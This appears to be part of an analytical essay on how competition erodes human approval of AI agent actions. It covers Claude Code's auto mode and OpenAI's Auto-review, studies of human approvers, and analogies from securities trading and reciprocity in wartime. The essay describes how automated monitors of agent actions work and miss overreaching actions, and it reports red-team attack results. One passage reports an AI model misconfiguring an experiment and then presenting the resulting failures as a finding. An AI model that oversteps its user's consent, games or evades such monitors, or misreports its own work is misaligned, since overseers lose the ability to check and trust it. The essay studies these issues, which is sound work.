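The burden of waiting for a person can erode a confirmation rule only if somebody acts on it, and the pressure would probably pass through four groups.

Users feel the delay first. Before Anthropic released auto mode, Zhou had begun building his own substitute at Nuro. Engineers there hated minding the prompts, but the company's security and legal staff thought skipping permissions altogether was too dangerous. Zhou's system sent each pending action to a small AI model, approved the routine ones automatically (about 90% of them), and passed anything sensitive to a person over Slack, a workplace chat service. The pressure therefore led to a substitute for the prompts rather than their removal, mostly because Nuro had ruled out skipping permissions.

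*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the economics of AI agents, argues that people will use agents mainly either to get better decisions or to get decisions of similar or even lower quality with much less effort. Demand for agents comes partly from the fact that their time costs less than their users' time. Each approval takes up the user's time, so between two products with similar results, many buyers will choose the one that requires fewer approvals. The satisfied customers in Vorwerck's post fit this pattern. A manager at the health company Garner, for example, says that employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours. However, Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they are better evidence of what it expects to sell than of what most buyers want.

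Vendors then change the default, as Anthropic did in August 2026. Users who want the old prompts have to look for them, and a competitor that keeps prompting seems slow.

Regulators would be the last to relax the requirement. If most of an industry already works without approvals, a regulator that insists on them is asking every firm to slow down at once, and the firms will point to foreign rivals that don't have to. Granting an exemption would be easier. There is less evidence for this step than for the others, since few regulators have yet had to decide how often an AI agent must stop for a person's approval.

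The chain can break at any of these points. Nuro's lawyers broke it once, and a large enough damages award might break it across a whole industry. The chain can also lead firms to drop human approval before they have a substitute. A Palo Alto Networks survey covered in *AI agents are joyriding through production environments* (Wagner, 2026) found that companies let agents change code and live systems without being able to trace those agents or stop them quickly. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and has an interest in alarming its customers, but if the survey is right, some firms have given up approval and have little in its place.

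### What the waiting buys

Approval is worthwhile only if it prevents losses greater than its cost. Suppose the approver's time costs $90 an hour, so that the 40 approvals in a single task cost $30. Suppose also that one task in a thousand includes a disastrous command and that the approver catches half of these. The approvals then prevent one disaster in every 2,000 tasks on average, so they pay for themselves only if the average disaster costs more than $60,000. Including the cost of the delay would raise that threshold.

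The same approver spends 75 cents' worth of time deciding on a $1 million payment. Under the same assumption about catching mistakes, the check would be worthwhile even if only one such payment in 600,000 were wrong, so competition gives a company little reason to drop such a check.

Agents still make many mistakes. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing charts, and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including these two, met that standard.

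*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in the previous round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's requirements on average. Even so, Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Only someone who knew the subject could see that a bad setting had caused them.

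This is good evidence for human review but weaker evidence for confirmation requirements. Epoch graded finished work, and most of the faults it found were poor judgment or poor design, which an approver looking at one command at a time would probably miss. A person who reads the result before anyone relies on it is much more likely to catch them. Companies also have their own reasons to keep that kind of review, since customers complain about bad work. They will give it up when reviewers stop finding faults. For example, Epoch now partly automates one simple kind of chart because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

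A company will value human approval more if it expects to be liable for an agent's mistakes, since an approval that prevents only other people's losses looks like pure waste to the company. Shahidi and colleagues say that who should pay is still contested. The candidates include the person who delegated the decision, the person who acted on the agent's output, and the firms that built or deployed the agent. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll software company Gusto, checks each action by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure, and told Vorwerck that "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

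Approval can also protect trust, which is harder to measure. Zhou uses auto mode for all his own coding, but he reads every code review that Claude writes for him before it goes to a colleague. Evan Magnussen at Garner configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, because he doesn't like Claude acting on his behalf with them. They keep the approval because a clumsy message would have their name on it and reading one takes little time. Neither man seems worried about an expensive disaster.

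### How orders outran people in securities trading

Securities trading went through this change well before AI agents existed. High-frequency traders, who use computers to place large numbers of very fast orders, accounted for less than 10% of US share trading at the start of the 2000s and more than 70% by 2011, according to The Brattle Group's *Trading at the speed of Light* (2011). Over roughly the same period, the average time to execute one of their orders fell from several seconds to milliseconds or even microseconds. Adding a 30-second approval would make a three-second order take 11 times as long and a one-millisecond order about 30,000 times as long.

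People had handled orders mainly because there was no other way to trade. The history therefore shows how competition affects a human check protected by little except habit. A check required by law might have lasted longer. But after things had gone wrong, regulators could have required a person to check orders, and they chose other requirements instead.

On May 6, 2010, a trader at a mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. He could have managed the sale himself, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, but he used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Heavier trading made it sell faster, even when the trading was heavy because the market was falling. A sale of that size would usually take five hours, according to Posner's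 *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, but this one took 20 minutes. At its lowest point that day, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below its opening level. Regulators blamed the sale for setting off the plunge, though later explanations have included deliberate manipulation.

During the flash crash, some firms switched to manual trading but could not keep up with the volume, according to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash*. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at CME, the futures exchange, halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and prices began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, even though the fund's algorithm went on selling until 2:51. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is happening in a market. The timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but it suggests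 that a delay can slow escalation even when nobody uses it to think.

High-frequency trading firms also had automatic stops. According to testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, they stop trading when their data looks wrong and stay out until they can figure out the problem. The software makes the urgent decision to stop, and people can take their time deciding whether to restart. This would be sensible for many AI agents, because stopping unnecessarily is usually safer than continuing when something is wrong.

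Later that month the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said that the exchanges and the industry's self-regulatory body had proposed automatic five-minute pauses for individual stocks that moved too sharply. In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like errors or duplicates. The rule doesn't require a person to confirm orders. An identifiable person is still responsible, because the broker must review the controls at least once a year and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

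### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, was the first company the SEC penalized under the rule. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened, though Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In July 2012 Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched the old code on. Years earlier, Knight had also moved the function that the old code used to detect when an order was complete.

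When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server received 212 ordinary customer orders and began filling them over and over. In 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

People were watching for much of this time. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Soon after the opening, senior employees saw an unusually large position building up. Their monitoring tool could not stop orders, gave no alerts and did not display the limits, so a viewer had to know a limit already to notice that Knight had passed it. Knight also had no procedure for shutting the system down. The technology staff tried to repair it while it was running, and at one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated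 the old code there too.

This was a failure of people on the loop, but per-action approval would not have been a realistic alternative. The server made about 1,500 trades a second, and one person spending 30 seconds on each trade, day and night, would have needed almost four years to review them all. A person could have approved the 212 customer orders in under two hours, but the fault was in what the software did after receiving the orders, not in the orders themselves.

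Two other safeguards might well have worked. An automatic limit could have cut off new orders once Knight's total position grew too large, as the rule required, and a second technician could have checked the installation. The SEC found that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server and prevented the episode. Knight had no written procedure requiring one. The double-check would have been a human confirmation, and because installing software is a rare event, waiting an hour to finish it would have cost Knight almost nothing.

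Knight paid a $12 million penalty, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was small compared with Knight's $460 million trading loss, so the law probably gave the firm little additional reason to prevent another. But such a loss gives a reason to improve only to the firm that suffers it and perhaps its more attentive rivals, while the rule applies to every broker with market access, including those that have not had such a loss.

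### Which work can afford to wait

The test of operational incompatibility gives very different answers for different kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Does waiting forfeit the advantage? | Does it endanger whoever waits? | Would every redesign fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds decide (high-frequency trading, missile defense) | Yes | Yes: money in trading, lives in missile defense | No in trading, disputed in missile defense |
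| Long or parallel tasks (coding, overnight research) | Often, if a person approves every action | Rarely | No |
| Rare, slow or irreversible actions (large payments, deleting live data, installing trading software) | No | Rarely | No |

A high-frequency trader fails the first two parts of the test almost as clearly as a submarine did. The trader's whole advantage is speed, and one who leaves an old price standing for 30 seconds will lose money to anyone faster. But trading could be redesigned. Limits and pauses can block many errors and slow a panic, and the yearly certificate names someone to blame. These measures don't preserve human authority over the individual order. Few people seem to miss that authority in trading, though they might feel differently if the decision were whether to fire a missile.

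Some urgent actions don't have to wait for a person because they can be reversed. A security agent can cut an infected laptop off the network and ask afterward, since someone can reconnect the laptop in a minute.

Coding and research agents are in the middle. Requiring a person to approve each action removes much of their advantage, especially at night or when one person runs several agents, so competition puts pressure on that rule. But waiting rarely endangers anyone, and the rule can be redesigned so that a person approves the plan, the agent works on a copy, and a person reviews the result before it reaches customers. By the test, approval of each action will probably erode here, but approval of the plan and the result could last.

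Waiting for a person does the least harm when the action is rare or the process is already slow. Terminal 3's human resources director approves the payroll limits once a month, and an hour's delay would hardly matter. Negotiation can be slow too. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to bargain earlier and for longer than people do, because an agent's time is cheap, and they imagine one that starts negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026. That agent could wait overnight for its user to approve the lease.

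These categories aren't fixed, because agents can make a rare action common. Shahidi and colleagues point out that employers already receive several times as many job applications as before because applying has become easier, and they expect agents to attempt many tasks that people would not have thought worth the effort. A company that makes three large purchases a month can easily have someone approve each one. If its agents start making three hundred, the approver will need two and a half hours a month at 30 seconds each, and far longer to check them properly. The company would then have to hire another approver, raise the threshold, or accept that nobody is really reading the requests.

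## What happened to approval prompts in coding agents

Programmers already get hundreds of approval requests, and Claude Code is the best-documented case. In March 2026, it still asked users to approve almost everything it did. By autumn, Anthropic had handed most of those decisions to a second AI model.

### How Claude Code stopped asking

Until then, Anthropic's default setting required a person to approve every file write and shell command. Users who got tired of this could set up a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can reach, but sandboxes took work to maintain. They could also start the agent with a flag that turned off the prompts. Users who kept the prompts approved 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published on March 25, 2026.

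Auto mode came out that month as a research preview for Team plan customers, who had to turn it on themselves. Anthropic advised them to use it in isolated environments.

On August 7 Anthropic announced that new sessions on its individual and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it, though some would be asked once whether to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging individual and Team subscribers for the reviewer's extra computation. Enterprise customers and those who reached Claude through cloud providers got a little more time to consider the change. Auto mode had become their built-in default too by September 28, when the engineer Aleinikov (2026) compared the agent's six modes in *Claude Code Modes Compared*. On October 22 Anthropic announced an extension to most Claude apps, due the following week.

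### How the automated reviewer decides

An action in auto mode passes through up to three filters:

1. The software checks the user's own rules and a list of harmless tools. Reading and searching files usually goes ahead at once. Very broad permissions, such as a rule that allows any Python command, don't count in this mode, because a Python script can do nearly anything.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without review, with a few exceptions. Version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code, usually lets the user undo them.
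3. Most other actions go to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

The reviewer itself works in two stages, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. The first is a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the case and may clear it. Anthropic measured both stages in March:

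| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts needless blocks from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also makes the reviewer miss more cases in which the agent did go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic had only 52 such cases, so the 17% is rough. The substitute for human approval still involved the same trade-off between speed and protection as the prompts, and Anthropic gave up some protection.

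The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. Anthropic removed these so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision and hostile text on a web page could not reach the reviewer. A person answering an approval prompt has no such protection. Without this material, however, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it wants to cancel or made it up.

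In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. In its current documentation, Anthropic tells users to name the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" doesn't clear a block on overwriting history, because it doesn't name the branch. Users can therefore still authorize a risky step, but they do it in an instruction instead of at a prompt.

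When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and usually tries a safer route. After too many blocks, the approval prompts return until the user approves an action. Unattended runs have no user to prompt, so in March Anthropic shut them down at that point. Now the blocked action isn't carried out and the agent keeps working.

### What OpenAI and others did

OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox and by default asks a person before it does anything outside it. On March 7, charley-oai (2026), a contributor to its public code, proposed letting a second agent, the "guardian", answer those requests in *Add Smart Approvals guardian review across core, app-server, and TUI*. The change became part of Codex on March 13, twelve days before Anthropic's engineering post. At first, users had to switch it on, according to *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026).

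OpenAI released the guardian as Auto-review in late April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from inside the company. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Manual approval would have interrupted people for the other 720. The guardian approved 713 of those and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

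OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the approver changes but the limits on the agent stay the same. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, OpenAI's automated reviewer, called the guardian, can read the agent's messages to the user and the results of the agent's commands. Users can approve an action that the guardian has refused, but only for one retry, which the guardian also reviews. For some kinds of action, it can refuse again despite the user's approval.

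On August 7, the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released a version of Codex with a simple command-line option for handing approvals to the guardian (*Codex CLI v0.147.0*, 2026). The timing may well be a coincidence, since the previous stable version had come out only two days earlier.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a May 2026 survey, reports that the coding agent Devin asks people to approve a plan instead of each step. Some general-purpose agents show little more than "Allow this action?" The most common design in the survey was still a prompt for each command, which showed the raw command on a single line and gave users the least information to judge by.

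### Whether competition or safety explains the timing

What happened in March probably had a shared cause. Agents could now work for hours, but approval prompts kept interrupting them, and users were turning the prompts off. Copying can't explain it, because OpenAI's code was public before Anthropic announced anything, and Anthropic could hardly have built and tested its own reviewer in twelve days. Zhou, the engineer at Nuro, had also been working on a similar idea.

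Trębacz and colleagues object to approval prompts on both safety and productivity grounds. Frustrated users switch to a mode with no restrictions, write rules that let almost anything through, or approve commands they don't understand. A sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command that began with the word "python". Trębacz and colleagues also complain that a team of expert agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission to fetch google.com.

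Both companies already offered a mode with almost no checks, which was faster than using a reviewer. Concern for safety therefore explains fairly well why they built a reviewer instead of just encouraging people to skip the prompts.

It is less convincing as an explanation for the new default. In March Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approved every action carefully. The feature was for people who would otherwise skip the prompts, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. In August it compared auto mode with the average user, but the new default also applied to careful users. Anthropic had better evidence by then, which is a good reason to change course. But it also told customers that the reviewer was now free on most plans, that it had beaten Codex in a security test, and that people who used it produced more code.

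That last claim rests on a comparison among business customers who had adopted auto mode, where its users submitted about 25% more pull requests. In the months before August, these users had chosen the mode themselves, so they may already have been keener programmers. Submitting more changes also doesn't mean submitting more good ones. The figure is still useful as evidence of what Anthropic thought would appeal to buyers.

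Competition to offer long, unattended work seems to explain the timing of the change better than safety does, but safety seems to better explain its form. No public document shows that either company acted because the other had.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's main evidence for the new default was an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though nothing dangerous could run.

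The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer performed equally well regardless of session length.

Keeping both checks would have helped very little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands the reviewer missed. If real approvers are as inattentive as the testers, the earlier estimate overstated the value of approval. At a catch rate of 13.6% instead of 50%, the average disaster would have to cost about $220,000, not $60,000, to justify 40 approvals.

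But the testers weren't working on their own projects. A wrong approval couldn't delete their files or get them into trouble, and they may have mainly wanted to finish. An engineer with access to a live database has more reason to read the prompts. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest all along, which could explain the decline over a session.

An independent experiment the same month had a very different result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people who didn't work in software to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Some had to approve or block each of its 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. This group blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

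| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's per-action approvers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 professional testers | 34 people outside the software industry |
| Their task | A coding study | Supervising an assistant |
| Bad requests | One in a session | Seven out of 18 |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A description in plain language |
| Share of bad requests refused | 13.6% | 59.6% |

Yan's participants had nothing real at stake either, so low stakes alone can't explain the testers' poor performance. It probably mattered more that Yan's participants were mainly there to supervise, understood what they were reading and saw bad requests often. The comparison is loose, since buying $12 of travel insurance differs greatly from wiping a disk. Even so, the 13.6% catch rate seems to reflect the particular kind of prompt at least as much as the people responding to it.

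In Yan's second group, an AI model approved the routine actions and sent ten to the participant, including all seven bad ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the bad actions, no better than the first group, even though they saw fewer prompts. But a session of 18 actions is too short to cause much fatigue, so the experiment can't show whether fewer prompts help someone who would otherwise get hundreds.

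### What a high approval rate means

By August, Anthropic put the approval rate for permission prompts at 97% and called this a sign that many users click by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of that. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, almost the same as the 100% approved by someone who never read them. OpenAI's guardian approves around 99% of what it reviews, and people don't take that as evidence of inattention.

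Anthropic also reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they evidently read plans. But rejecting a plan is an ordinary part of the work, because the button for it is labeled "keep planning" and lets the user ask for changes. A rejected plan may be safe but not what the user had in mind.

This fits what developers say about themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Asked why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, while 34% said it was about to run a risky command. People may therefore keep reading the plans they approve, even when nothing seems dangerous, because doing so helps them get the result they want.

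Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts were failing. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow shell commands by June 2026, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had at some point either bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

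Users who let agents act without asking for approval take a risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't reveal what the command would do. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. Because the reports cover only mishandled files, they can't show how often prompts prevented harm.

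For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. About 48% of those who answered the questions on permissions said they read the requests carefully, 21% approved by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that prompts defeated the purpose of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. By the same reasoning, a user who clicks "don't ask again" has not necessarily decided that the check was useless.

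In the same survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that were true of most users, the testers should have caught far more than 13.6%. Either people overestimate how careful they are or they are more careful on their own machines, and the surveys can't show which.

### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded each one for harm. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database.

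This comes closer to everyday use than the tester study, but users chose their own modes, so the people and tasks in each may have differed. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, 100,000 manual sessions would include about 6.3 with serious harm and 100,000 auto mode sessions about 7.2, reversing the ranking. Nothing suggests the flagging rates differ this much, but the comparison depends on them.

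About half of users had broad rules in place, so some of the harmful commands in the "manual approval" sessions may have run without anyone seeing a prompt.

Customers' figures are no easier to interpret. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Vorwerck takes as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But false alarms could also explain that figure. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as it did in March, a session of 25 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of including a block.

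Outside firms tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, reported its findings and Anthropic made changes, the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, compared with 5.83% against an OpenAI model under Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude with no reviewer, so most of the difference came from the models. OpenAI updated Auto-review after the test.

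Auto mode likely protects the average user better than the old prompts did, but the evidence doesn't show that it is better than a careful person.

### How agents weaken their supervisors

Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face and two colleagues think the problem goes deeper than too many prompts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." Their argument runs roughly as follows:

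1. An agent usually does well, so its supervisor rarely has to step in.
2. The supervisor does less of the work personally, and gradually loses both the skill to do it and a sense of what is going on.
3. When the agent makes a rare and serious mistake, the supervisor is poorly prepared to notice it or take over.
4. If companies treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next agent, they may teach it to write plans that are easy to approve.

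The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the first three steps in 1983 as an irony of automation. Automation bias makes the problem worse, and so do two related habits. People become complacent when a machine is usually reliable, and they agree more readily with a recommendation they see before forming their own view. An approval prompt encourages all of these because the agent has already chosen the command and the user only has to approve it.

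Experience and knowledge don't seem to make developers much more careful about approvals. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully read most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. It was 70% among developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices, against 43% among those who had not. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavy users hearing more stories does not seem to fully explain it. People who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more careless approval than others for six of the seven types of action.

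These are volunteers' reports about themselves, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight. The reports do suggest that reviewing the finished code can't replace checking the agent's actions. A command that reads a password or deletes a backup may leave no trace in the code.

The evidence for lasting damage to supervisors' skills is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues draw heavily on other kinds of automation and on studies of chatbot users, including one that measured brain activity during essay writing. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within a single session, which suggests fatigue or habit rather than lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues present the fourth step, about training, as a potential feedback loop, which is a plausible worry. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results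 for the user to judge, while the user of an agent must follow and authorize a long series of actions as they happen.

Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that people get worse at supervising agents, but they want to help the supervisors. They would have people record their own view before seeing the agent's, review related actions together, take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI. They would also plant known errors in an agent's output and give anyone who misses them a rest or more training. Anthropic essentially ran this planted-error test on 1,053 people, and used the result as a reason to take most of the checking away from people.

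Competition makes that response more likely. Most of these remedies take time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance on AI. They also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. A vendor that adopted all of them would have a slower product that annoyed its customers, while an automated reviewer makes the product faster and more pleasant to use. Yan's results suggest that clearer prompts might have kept human approval partly effective, but vendors had little commercial reason to test them.

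### Which form of erosion this was

For shell commands, the approval requirement was mainly replaced. It had already become a formality for many users, and others had exempted most commands or turned the prompts off for their own sessions. Individual users abandoned the prompts first and the vendors followed, whereas the navies abandoned the prize rules on orders from the top.

File edits inside the project folder, by contrast, are now usually exempt from the rule. In March, Claude Code asked about every edit by default, but these edits now usually go ahead without a decision by a person or the reviewer. Codex's sandbox allows even more, and in OpenAI's illustration it let through about 93% of actions without review. This is fairly safe for code because edits can be undone, but no one has approved them.

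The new arrangement probably catches more errors for users who had stopped reading the prompts. It may catch fewer for those who still read them, unless they switch back to Manual mode. It serves the other purposes of approval less well, because users remain responsible for what the agent does but now see less of it, and the pause before each command has almost disappeared.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but a user in a hurry can ignore the advice. An organization that wants a person to approve every such change has to write its own rule that triggers an approval prompt.

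## Whether reciprocity can hold the rules in place

A company that requires human confirmation bears the delay alone unless its competitors have the same rule. Reciprocity, in which each company complies because the others do and stops if they stop, might keep the rule in place. It needs no court or police, so it is often the only way to enforce a rule between countries at war. But it works only if the other side finds out about a violation and can make the violator regret it.

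### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually model this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every round, two rivals each decide whether to keep a rule or break it. A rival gets:

- T for breaking the rule while the other keeps it
- R if both keep it
- P if both break it
- its worst result for keeping the rule alone

Each party gets T if it alone breaks the rule, R if both keep it, and P if both break it. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. In a single round, each party does better by breaking the rule, whatever the other does. Both therefore break it and get P, although both would have preferred R.

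This can change if they expect to meet again. Suppose both keep the rule until one of them breaks it, and after that both break it forever. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a rival gives to the next round compared with this one. A patient company has a high d, while a startup that may run out of money next month has a low one. Keeping the rule for good is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d)

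and breaking it now is worth

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP/(1 − d).

Keeping the rule is at least as good when

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. Restraint can last if both rivals care at least half as much about the next round as about this one.

Suppose breaking the rule brings a bigger speed advantage, which raises T to 9. The threshold becomes 6/8, or 0.75. Faster agents could increase the speed advantage in this way, because waiting for a person would then take up more of the total time.

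The threshold also rises if the harm from mutual violation falls mostly on outsiders, such as people whose records an agent deletes, because the rivals then lose little when both break the rule. If P is 2.8 and T is 5 again, the threshold is 2/2.2, or 0.91. If P rose above 3, even very patient rivals would not keep the rule, because both would prefer not to have it.

So far, each rival in the model sees a violation after one round. If cheating goes unseen for L rounds, the cheater collects T in each of them, and d to the power L must meet the threshold. The table shows how large d must then be.

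| | Seen after 1 round | After 6 rounds | After 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs 5, 3, 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Speed advantage (T = 9) | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Harm falls on outsiders (P = 2.8) | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A rival with a d of 0.9 would keep the rule in the first case if the other rival would detect cheating within six rounds. With the speed advantage, the other would have to detect it within two rounds. When outsiders bear the harm, this rival would cheat even if the other detected it after one round.

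Punishing forever is also a poor way to handle mistakes. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of skipping a required approval in any week. The weekly chance that at least one of them does is 63%, so an agreement that ended with the first violation would probably not last two weeks. An agreement with a shorter punishment would survive more mistakes but deter less. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a two-round punishment works if d is at least 0.62, but a one-round punishment works only if d is 1. If T were 9, deterring even a perfectly patient rival would take at least three rounds of expected punishment.

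### What happened in twentieth-century wars

James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, tested whether reciprocity enforces the laws of war. He argues that a treaty helps by making clear what each side can expect of the other. Without that clarity, people may break a rule they would have liked to keep. In Morrow's (2009) battlefield model in *Modeling Minutia*, some soldiers commit violations only because they expect to meet an enemy who will. The same two armies can settle into a pattern where violations are rare or one where everyone commits them, depending on their expectations.

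The draft chapters in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009) cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow and his colleague Hyeran Jo took each pair of enemies that fought and rated how each side treated the other on nine issues, including gas, prisoners and conduct at sea. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case, and Germany's treatment of French prisoners is another. They scored how serious and how frequent the violations were and grouped the results into four levels. For the 947 cases in the main count, which leaves out declarations of war, the results were:

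| Level of compliance | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full: no reported violations | 385 | 41% |
| High: minor violations, or rare serious ones | 306 | 32% |
| Low: frequent serious violations | 195 | 21% |
| None: the side ignored the rule | 61 | 6% |

The two sides' conduct tended to match. In a slightly larger set of 1,066 cases, both sides were at the same level in 580, or 54%, compared with about a third if their conduct had been unrelated. They were more than one level apart in only 76. But in the 60 cases where one side ignored a rule altogether, the other did the same in only 12.

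A brutal war may push both sides into violations at once, so matching conduct doesn't prove reciprocity. Each rating covers a whole war, so it can't show who was responding to whom. Morrow tried to separate reciprocity from the effects of a brutal war with statistical controls, including one for how deadly the war was, and still found reciprocity. The dates of first violations give some further support. After one side's first violation, the other had almost a five-in-six chance of committing its own within five days, though this could also reflect heavy fighting.

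In the raw figures, full compliance was only slightly more common when both enemies had ratified the latest treaty on an issue (42%) than when they had not (39%). But after adjusting for the issue, the type of government and other differences, Morrow finds that joint ratification roughly doubles how strongly each side responds to the other's conduct. This makes retaliation more likely after a serious violation, but the prospect of retaliation also seems to deter some violations. Compliance was worst in pairs where only one side had ratified.

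These numbers come from a draft, and the published work supports the conclusions more firmly than it supports the exact figures. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, also reports that joint ratification strengthens reciprocity. Democracies that ratify a treaty are more likely to comply with it, he finds, while ratification alone doesn't change how other governments behave. In a short review, *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, Posner interprets the finished book as showing that governments follow the law when it serves their interests.

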